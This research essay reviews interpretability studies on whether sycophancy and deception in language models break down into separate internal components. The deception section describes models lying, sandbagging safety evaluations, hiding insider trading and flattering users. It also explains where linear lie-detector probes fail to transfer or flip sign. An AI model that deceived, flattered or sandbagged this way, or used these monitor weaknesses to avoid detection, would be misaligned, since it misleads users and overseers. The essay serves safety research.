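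*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies double dissociation, a strict standard from neuropsychology, to language models. Neuropsychologists consider two abilities distinct if some patients lose only the first and others lose only the second. To show that two behaviours in a language model are distinct, researchers must be able to change either one without changing the other.

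### Separate directions for agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* seems to meet this standard. The study sorts replies by whether the user's claim is true and whether the model agrees with it:

| | The user's claim is true | The user's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

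The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. In a typical example, the user says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with a false claim. They also added praise to some of the replies. The users introduced themselves as professors so that calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be clearly excessive.

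The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour by comparing activations at the end of replies that showed the behaviour with those at the end of all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but this had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

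This is surprising because the model repeats the user's answer in both kinds of agreement. One might have expected a single agreement feature that is sometimes too active.

Steering also seemed to separate the behaviours. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed neither of the other two by more than 1.0 on average. When the researchers removed one behaviour's directions from the later layers, they could no longer detect that behaviour but could still detect the others.

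The case for treating praise as separate from agreement is fairly strong, but the steering test for praise was narrow. The model had to complete "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the praise direction also shifted one of the other behaviours by 7.9 points on average.

It is less clear that the direction represents sycophantic praise in particular, because the study counted all praise as sycophantic. A later paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), defines sycophantic praise as the amount by which praise exceeds what the situation warrants. How much praise is warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is compared with what one would expect from that user. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves congratulations that would be excessive for an engineer. To avoid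 excessive praise, a model therefore has to estimate both the quality of the contribution and the user's ability. These estimates could be separate parts of sycophantic praise, even if praise itself has a single direction.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the estimate of quality matters. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies overall, but in 41.9 per cent of its replies about moral reasoning and only 0.3 per cent of those about chemistry. This may be because a model can more easily assess whether a chemistry answer is right. The difference might also arise because people compliment one another more when discussing morality, and the model has learned to do the same.

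### Two shared parts that look like two kinds

The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate is weaker, because two shared parts could produce the same results. The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose the model adds a pattern a to its activation when it agrees with the user, and a perpendicular pattern c when the user's claim is true. Leaving out whatever all the replies have in common, the four averages are:

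- **Genuine agreement:** a + c
- **Sycophantic agreement:** a
- **Incorrect disagreement:** c
- **Correct disagreement:** 0

The study compares each behaviour with all the other replies. In one of its tests there were 10,000 cases of each kind of agreement and 20,000 of disagreement, which suggests that the four groups were equal in size. The two directions are then:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** a − (a + c + c + 0)/3 = ⅔(a − c)
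- **Genuine agreement:** (a + c) − (a + c + 0)/3 = ⅔(a + c)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is (|a|² − |c|²)/(|a|² + |c|²), where |a| and |c| are the lengths of a and c. If c is 7 per cent as long as a, the similarity is 0.99. If c is 93 per cent as long, the similarity is 0.07, so the directions are almost perpendicular even though they consist of the same two parts. The fall in similarity therefore requires only that the model represents the truth of the claim more strongly in later layers.

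The published similarities compare the main directions across nine datasets, not the raw differences used here, but the individual datasets show the same pattern.

The formula is the same if the second part is the truth of the model's answer rather than of the user's claim. The truth of the answer may be the better candidate, because the researchers read the activations after the answer. It also has some independent support from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, whose earlier work supplied eight of the nine datasets. They found that language models represent true and false statements differently even when no user has expressed an opinion.

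Two shared parts would also explain why steering towards sycophantic agreement hardly changes genuine agreement. The steering would push the model both towards agreeing and away from the truth. Both pushes favour the sycophantic reply when the user's claim is false, but they work against each other when the claim is true.

The main steering test couldn't rule out that a single direction controls both sycophantic and genuine agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so any increase in agreement had to be sycophantic and any decrease had to come from genuine agreement. The researchers increased sycophantic agreement and reduced genuine agreement, so steering along a single agreement direction would have given much the same result.

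A second test, which used questions that people often get wrong, didn't have this problem. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its replies and with true claims in 6.2 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
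| Towards genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |

These effects are small, but if there were a single agreement direction, the values in both columns would have changed together. The results fit either two separate mechanisms or two shared parts.

Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations with the same data. If agreement and the truth of the answer are the only parts, subtracting the average for sycophantic agreement from the average for genuine agreement should leave the truth pattern, and subtracting the average for incorrect disagreement from the average for correct disagreement should leave the same pattern. A dedicated mechanism for sycophancy would add something only to the average for sycophantic agreement, so the two differences would not match. A mismatch would be harder to interpret than a match, because the model may also represent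 whether the user's claim is true.

### A direction that weakens both kinds of agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that steering was much less selective. Llama 3 8B played a friend in a casual chat, and the user stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. In separate conversations, the user took the opposite side. If the model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is not expressing a preference of its own.

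On seven of 25 topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time. Before steering, its agreement was above 90 per cent both on these topics and on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Steering it towards disagreement reduced agreement by 89 per cent on the topics and by 14 per cent on the facts. The activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets of directions.

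This study and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* probably disagree because of several differences in method. This study steered the model at layer 8 of 32, and in the other study the two kinds of agreement share a direction in early layers. The steering direction came from comparing all agreement with all disagreement, so it may represent agreement in general. The activations came from just before the reply, when there was no answer yet to be true or false.

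Sycophancy also means different things in the two studies. The model almost never agreed with false statements about well-established facts, and most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea and coffee. The differences between the activations for the two kinds of agreement may therefore partly reflect whether the topic was a matter of taste or of fact.

If the direction overlaps equally with both kinds of agreement, the overlap doesn't explain why it reduced one so much more than the other. The paper suggests that the difference may emerge while the model writes its reply, or that it lies in components too small for the analysis to detect. Another possibility is that two contributions add together to produce agreement. For example, a friendly prompt might add 2 points of support for agreeing, correctly identifying a statement as true might add 3, and steering might subtract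 2.5. The model would agree if the total were above zero, and more reliably as the total rose. The scores in this table are invented, but the last column gives the study's results from a test at half the main steering strength.

| Prompt and statement | Score before | Score after | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly prompt, matter of taste | 2 | −0.5 | 93% → 41% |
| Friendly prompt, true statement | 5 | 2.5 | 100% → 97% |
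| Neutral prompt, true statement | 3 | 0.5 | 100% → 70% |

The sum reproduces the order of the results, including the odd one that steering reduced agreement with true statements more when the prompt was neutral. But the explanation was made after the fact, and it doesn't fit the result for the prompt that asked for an expert's honest assessment. Agreement with true statements then fell only to 93 per cent, although this prompt made the model no friendlier. Perhaps the prompt gives more weight to the model's knowledge. If something like this sum is right, agreement is like the healthy diet in that several contributions can make up for one another.

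### The user's opinion as a part

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the user's opinion through the network and found a better candidate for an identifiable part of sycophancy. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice science questions, sometimes adding a user remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They studied only the questions that the model answered correctly without the remark and incorrectly with it.

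One layer at a time, the researchers copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the run without the remark into the run with it. If this restored the right answer, the activation it replaced must have carried whatever caused the error. The effect began around layer 12, but the model's answer could not be read from the activation until layer 17.

A control experiment helped to identify what the activation carried in layers 12 to 16. The user expressed no opinion, and the researchers changed the correct letter by swapping the letters of two answers. Copying activations then had almost no effect before layer 17. The activation in layers 12 to 16 therefore seems to carry the user's opinion and not yet an answer.

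Chen and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. These are the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. They found two groups:

- **Opinion heads** are in the earlier layers and matter only when the user has stated an opinion. A probe could read the user's wrong answer from their output, but it was much worse at reading the correct answer.
- **Answer retrieval heads** are in the later layers and fetch whichever answer the model is about to give. They do this with or without an opinion from the user.

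Sycophantic agreement then results from an ordinary process for choosing an answer, with the user's opinion as an extra input. This is the clearest case so far of sycophancy having parts. The retrieval heads pass the reuse test because the model also uses them to answer honestly. The opinion heads largely pass the removal test because switching off a few of them eliminated most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions.

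The opinion heads partly pass the independence test. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. The same heads also carried the user's opinion when the user gave it later in the conversation or described an answer without naming it. But the model gave in to the user in all these cases, so researchers still need to check whether the heads carry the opinion when the model summarises it or argues against it.

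Researchers should also check whether the same attention heads carry a user's correct opinions. If they do, genuine and sycophantic agreement would share this step and differ in whether the user was right. This would support shared parts over two separate mechanisms.

The study also provides good evidence that giving in to a stated opinion and giving in to doubt are different kinds of sycophancy. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", the opinion heads had no alternative answer to carry, and a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another. At least the first kind of sycophancy has parts. Experiments that use one kind of pressure may not reveal much about the other.

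### Facts and opinions in two models

The number of kinds of sycophancy may also depend on the model. Baez and colleagues compared two kinds. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the model declines to take a side and then endorses the user's view. The researchers trained a probe on each kind and tested each probe on both.

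| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual cases (AUC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion cases (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion cases (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual cases (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy are nearly the same in Gemma but largely distinct in Llama. In Llama, the direction for opinion sycophancy changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the direction for factual sycophancy still changed it by 19. A double dissociation would require the second number to be close to zero.

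The distinct directions could be different mixtures of the same parts, as Joad and colleagues found for refusal, so they don't show that Llama has two unrelated mechanisms. Both varieties involve adopting the user's view, but one also involves dropping a correction and the other expressing an opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of conversations may also differ in irrelevant ways.

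Separating the two directions had a modest practical benefit. With a single combined direction, the researchers could reduce Llama's factual sycophancy to 11 per cent and its opinion sycophancy to 14 per cent before its replies deteriorated too much. With two directions, they reached 9 and 7 per cent. Some improvement was likely anyway, since they had two settings to adjust instead of one.

### Recipes made of personality traits

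Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) proposed in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* that sycophancy is a blend of more general traits. They took these traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six main traits and 24 narrower ones, and suggested five combinations for sycophancy. One adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, which should make a model defer warmly to whatever the user feels strongly about. Another combines flexibility, liveliness and a lack of fairness, which should produce enthusiastic flattery.

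The idea that sycophancy is a blend of traits is attractive because the same traits also apply outside sycophancy. A direction for anxiety, for instance, should also affect how a model writes about exams or illness. The idea also leads to exact predictions, since adding the directions for a given blend of traits should produce a particular style of sycophancy.

The paper doesn't test these predictions. It reports only how similar a sycophancy direction is to the directions for the six main traits in four small models. The most similar direction was extraversion. There was little or no similarity to conscientiousness, although the paper's simplest example of a recipe is agreeableness minus conscientiousness. A high similarity is also weak evidence that a trait is an ingredient of sycophancy, because the two kinds of reply might share superficial features, such as a lot of exclamation marks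 in both extraverted and sycophantic replies.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* mentions better evidence for a blend. Other researchers steered models towards a doubtful or scrutinising persona, which achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy they got by steering against sycophancy itself, even though the persona and sycophancy directions were largely unrelated. Steering towards the persona also preserved accuracy when the user was right. A more general trait can therefore influence sycophancy, but it could reduce sycophancy without being one of its parts.

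*Gotta Catch them all*, a follow-up to the recipes by the same team, studies three modes of sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. The researchers wrote a persona for each mode and a neutral one for comparison. The model responded as each persona to 948 situations in which somebody was under pressure to agree.

From layer 14 onwards, a probe could identify the persona from the model's activations every time. The replies were much harder to tell apart. A language model that had to classify them as one of the three modes, the neutral persona or an anti-sycophantic persona was right only 57.8 per cent of the time.

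### Whether a trait in the prompt can count as a discovery

The perfect score is weak evidence about sycophancy, because the researchers had written the traits into the prompts. The opening of the conflict-avoiding persona describes the model as a "highly risk-averse, cautious, and conflict-sensitive person". Each mode had a single fixed description, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had replied. The probe may have detected only which description the model had just read, in which case it would probably do as well with personas unrelated to sycophancy, such as people who love chess, sailing or gardening.

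The researchers anticipated this objection and wrote 80 new situations without personas. A new probe identified the intended mode with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. But each mode's situations shared a theme: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion, or an angry opponent. The probe could have detected these themes rather than the modes. The directions for the modes had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.12 with those from the persona experiment, so the two experiments may not have found the same thing.

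A probe from the persona experiment did somewhat better than this suggests. After the researchers corrected for the overall effect of having a persona, it identified the mode in 81.7 per cent of the new situations at layer 22, against 33 per cent for guessing. The model evidently represents something that a description of an anxious person and a threatening situation have in common. This shared feature could be an anxious motive for agreeing, or just the subject of conflict.

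Prompting a model to show a trait can still lead to a discovery if researchers find the same trait in a model that wasn't prompted to show it. For example, they could derive a direction for anxiety from stories about exams and operations that contain no disagreement, then check whether it becomes active when an ordinary chatbot gives in to an angry user and whether removing it makes the chatbot hold firm. If the chatbot gives in just as often after the removal, prompting for anxiety shows how to make a model act like an anxious person but doesn't explain why chatbots are sycophantic.

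### Why removing the modes changed so little

*Gotta Catch them all* also tested whether the directions for each mode were sufficient and necessary. To test sufficiency, the researchers added up to eight directions to a run with the neutral persona and measured the fraction of the mode's effect that this reproduced. To test necessity, they removed 32 directions from a run with the mode's own persona and measured how much the model's prediction of the next word changed, as a share of the change from deleting the whole layer's output.

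| Mode | Sufficiency (mean ± standard deviation) | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.063 |
| Winning approval | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 0.012 |

Only the result for winning approval is reliable. For the other two modes, the standard deviations are so large that in many situations the directions must have had no effect, the opposite effect, or several times the intended effect.

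The paper plausibly attributes the low necessity scores to redundancy. The three modes share a main direction, which the paper interprets as a general sycophantic state. No small group of attention heads was responsible for much of the effect. Removing the ten most important heads together had at most 4.4 per cent of the effect of deleting a layer.

A simpler explanation, however, is that later layers could have retrieved the information from the description of the persona, which was still in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions at one layer and one token, so the result doesn't show that the model stored the information in two places. To test for redundancy inside the model, researchers would have to remove the directions from every token and layer that could supply the same information.

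The scale also makes the effects look small because it compares them with deleting a whole layer, which is a drastic change. If deleting the layer shifts the model's predictions by 11 units, removing the mode's directions shifts them by 0.8 and removing random directions shifts them by 0.1, the score is (0.8 − 0.1)/(11 − 0.1), or 0.064. Removing the mode's directions would still have had eight times the effect of removing random ones.

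Chen and colleagues studied the same Gemma model and found that its opinion signal was spread over more heads than Llama's. Removing heads one after another still reduced sycophancy. This suggests that sycophancy in this model depends on several heads but not an unlimited number, as one would expect if it has duplicate parts.

### How sycophancy looks to readers

Sycophancy also divides into components when people rate a chatbot's replies. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 participants in three studies to read conversations and rate the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". They then grouped the statements that participants tended to rate alike. The final scale has eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

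Of the three groups, excitement made readers trust a chatbot more, obsequiousness made them trust it less, and uncritical agreement made no clear difference. Excitement was also the weakest sign of sycophancy. A chatbot instructed to be sycophantic scored far higher than a critical one on the other two groups, but only moderately higher on excitement.

Even so, the groups overlapped. A single general factor accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in total scores in the second study and 61 per cent in the third. Readers therefore perceive sycophancy as both a general trait and several narrower ones, much as general intelligence can exist alongside particular abilities.

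These results can't settle what happens inside a model, because readers judge only the text, and the modes in *Gotta Catch them all* show that different prompts can lead to replies that are hard to tell apart. Sycophancy scores were also more closely related to how agreeable the chatbot seemed to readers than to how extraverted it seemed, whereas Jain and colleagues found that extraversion was the trait closest to sycophancy in the models' activations.

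Uncritical agreement and obsequiousness had a correlation of 0.61 in the second study and 0.49 in the third, while *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found nearly perpendicular directions for agreement and praise. The design of the experiments may explain the difference. Rehani and colleagues used conversations from one chatbot told to agree and flatter, and another told to challenge the user. Agreement and flattery would go together in these conversations even if unrelated mechanisms produced them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* varied agreement and praise independently, which removed any natural connection between them from the data. Ratings of ordinary chatbots, with no instructions about either, would show how often the two occur together. Researchers could then switch off the opinion heads in those chatbots and see whether flattery declined along with agreement.

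## Whether the forms of deception share a common core

Whether different forms of deception share a common part matters more in practice than the same question about sycophancy. If they do, and the model represents that part, developers could train a detector on simple lies and use it to catch dangerous ones they have no examples of. Otherwise, the detector could miss some kinds of deception.

The best-known candidate for a single detector is a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

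1. The researchers insert a simple fact as the model's reply, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Before it, they place an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one.
3. They collect the activations over the reply, leaving out its last five tokens.
4. They train the probe to tell which of the two instructions came first.

The reply is the same in both cases, and the statement is meant to be cut off before it becomes true or false, so the probe can't succeed by detecting falsehoods. It has to use whatever the deceptive instruction changes in the activations, which researchers hope includes an intention to deceive.

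Although the probe was trained on simple facts, it scored above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety evaluation (sandbagging). But it also flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. An earlier analysis suggested that a similar probe mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

### Sixteen probes for sixteen kinds of deception

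Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores, and the facts for 2.5 per cent. They also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

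| Probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely across tests. In a game where the model had to convince the user of a falsehood, the original probe already scored 0.984. On questions from MASK about facts the model knew, it scored 0.374, while a probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697. With the original instructions, the probe scored only 0.518 on sandbagging, so the earlier score above 0.96 doesn't hold for every model.

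The 0.797 is too high as an estimate of what matched probes can achieve, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. Suppose all 16 probes are equally good, with a true AUC of 0.70, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 0.05. If these errors are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will be about 0.79 on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, since probes tested on the same replies tend to err in the same direction. But one of the datasets contains only 54 replies, so chance could have a large effect there.

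Natarajan and colleagues call the figure a ceiling, and they checked how much of it was due to chance. They picked the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The same probe came first 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Some probes therefore suit some datasets better, but to choose the right one, a developer would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

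The researchers then prompted a model to produce examples of each kind of deception. For 8 of the 16 kinds, the matching probe was among the three best, compared with 3 kinds expected by chance. Many of the other probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that several kinds share a signal.

The probes' scores fell into groups that only loosely match the meanings of the instructions. The probes for forgery and white lies are in the same group, while the counterfeiting probe is in a group of its own. Yet the forgery instruction asks for fabricated details or evidence, and the counterfeiting instruction asks for fake sources or evidence. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the strong influence of the instructions as a sign that the probes detect intent, but we would expect the same influence if the probes partly detected the instructions' wording.

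### Why a probe can score 0.14

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects lies that open models told in several situations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used it to test whether probes transfer from one type of lie to another. The probes' training data included 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table gives the AUC of a standard linear probe on four sets of lies by Mistral Small 3.1, at one-fifth and two-thirds of the model's depth.

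| What the model lies about | Earlier layer | Later layer | Probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model whether its reply had been deceptive and trained a new probe on half of each set. The high scores show that the activations contain information about all four types of lie, so the probes in the other columns failed because they did not transfer.

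An AUC of 0.14 means that the probe scores an honest reply higher than a lie 86 per cent of the time. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would have an AUC of about 0.5, so this one detects a real signal but with the wrong sign. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.86. But the reversal would also lower the 0.76 in the top row to 0.24, so it doesn't help a developer who can't tell which lies require it.

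Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of knowledge as the inverse of a direct fabrication, but the signal may have little to do with lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer in the same test: in 125 of 139 lies but only 135 of 2,000 honest replies. A detector that flagged denials as lies would therefore have an AUC of (1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000)/2, or 0.92. One that treated denials as a sign of honesty would score 0.08, close to the 0.12 scored by the benchmark's own probe. A probe could easily learn to treat denials as honest from examples in which the lies are confident false claims.

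*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Training with rewards led Gemma 2 9B to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe for the true number, trained only on conversations with allies, scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

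With allies, the true number and the answer the model is supposed to give always match, so the training examples can't determine which one the probe tracks. With rivals, the two are opposites, and a probe that tracks the required answer gets the truth exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true number was still readable while the model lied, though the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. A very low score is not evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

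Converting the activations into sparse autoencoder latents didn't improve transfer. In Gemma 2 27B, the standard probe scored 0.67 with either activations or latents on the model's claims about itself. On denials of hazardous knowledge, it scored 0.35 with activations and 0.31 with latents. If the latents had isolated a part that all lies share, the probe should have transferred better when using them.

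No single type of lie was always the best to train on either. At the later layer, fabrications worked best for the model's claims about itself, and omissions worked best for both sets of hazardous questions. A mixture of all three types was never the best. This is weak evidence against a strong common core, because we would expect a mixture to average out what is specific to each type, but Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

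### Separating truth from negation

One earlier failure of transfer is well explained by splitting the model's representation of truth into two parts. Probes trained to separate true from false affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", often fail on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced this to two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the statements are negated.

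Suppose the general direction adds 1 to the first number of an activation when a statement is true and subtracts 1 when it is false. The direction that depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated) adds 2 to the second number or subtracts 2 from it. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would then use the direction (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
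|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe ranks negated statements backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels the second component and leaves the general direction, (1, 0), which classifies all four cases correctly. A detector based on this direction identified simple lies with 95 per cent accuracy and more complex lies with 82 per cent.

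This is a small success for decomposition, because it identifies two components, states how they combine and predicts when a probe will fail. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, and the general direction about 10 per cent. Probes trained on affirmative statements there had an AUC near zero on negated ones, as the example predicts when the second component is larger. The two directions were about equally important at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general one dominated in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair as a passing stage in the computation rather than a universal property of truth in language models.

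The general direction may itself have parts. A reader of the forum summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether the direction was an elementary feature, and the reply was that the researchers couldn't rule out that it was a combination of other features.

The method did little to improve detection of the lies in Liars' Bench. Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe that uses a truth direction and a polarity direction. At the later layer, it scored 0.80, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.15 on the four sets, compared with 0.84, 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13 for the standard probe. Correcting for negation removes one source of confusion, but lies can differ from honest replies in many other ways.

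### Lies that nobody asked for

The original probe learns from instructions to deceive, but developers worry most about models that deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others gave it only an incentive to deceive. Another language model judged whether the replies to the incentive prompts were honest, fabricated something or left something out.

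Luikham computed a difference-in-means direction for each case. Over the tokens of the reply, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Two random directions in the 8,192-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√8,192, or 0.011.

This makes the overlap look more remarkable than it is. Activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, so two averages from similar text will often overlap more than random directions do. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100 dimensions matter in its data from a similar Llama model. With 100 dimensions, the chance figure would be about 0.1. A similarity of 0.519 is still well above that, but projecting one direction onto the other captures only 0.519², or 27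 per cent, of its squared length.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed cases, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones. The difference was larger when a classifier also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions. After training on spontaneous examples, it recognised 100 per cent of instructed fabrications and 92 per cent of instructed omissions.

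Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that finds them can also find the obvious ones. Another possible reason is that a probe trained on instructed examples can rely on signs of the instruction, which spontaneous deception lacks. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar but larger gap. Its detector separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely separated spontaneous deception from them.

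This weakens some claims about universality. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and concludes that deception has a largely shared geometry. But the models were small and had been told to lie. An instruction to lie could have a similar effect in every language, even if spontaneous lies have little in common.

Steering gave a different pattern. The table shows how deceptive the judge rated the replies, from 0 to 100, before and after Luikham added each direction.

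| Prompt | Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Gives an incentive to deceive | Omission | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| Asks for honesty | Fabrication | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| Asks for honesty | Omission | 1 | 82 | 81 |

Each direction works in the other's setting. The instructed direction was much better at causing fabrication, but the spontaneous one was at least as good at causing omission. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97 per cent of spontaneous fabrications honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86 per cent honest, compared with 35 per cent for random directions.

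The component that the two directions share probably does not explain these effects, because Luikham took the steering directions from the last token of the prompt, where the cosine similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008 at the layer reported. Two almost unrelated directions can apparently cause the same behaviour, as the several directions for refusal do. They may start different processes that both end in deception, or feed into a shared process in later layers.

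### Matching the prompt and the words

Researchers can test whether probes detect lying or something that usually accompanies it by removing the other differences between lies and honest replies. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for prompts in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They asked three models to adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 replies in total. They paired each false reply with a truthful one that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant.

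In this form, a probe could succeed only by recognising the persona's prompt. The researchers therefore also placed the truthful reply after that prompt, so that only the replies differed. Another test separated truthfulness from following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the researchers compared the correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

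| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row is a version of Goldowsky-Dill's probe. It did worse than guessing when the prompts were the same, and it mostly rated an obedient wrong answer as more honest than a disobedient right one. This tendency may also explain some of the probe's mistakes elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues describe a case in which the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company, answered truthfully about a safety problem, and the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

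The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data includes questions that the model must answer wrongly to obey, with each answer labelled as true or false. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confusion. The score of 0.976 is more informative, because the training data contained none of the personas.

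This result is evidence for a signal that persists across topics and prompts. The probe seems to detect a conflict between a reply and what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This isn't the same as deception, because a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request need not be trying to mislead anyone. The conflict is close to one candidate part of deception, the speaker's own belief, but it leaves out the speaker's intention and the listener.

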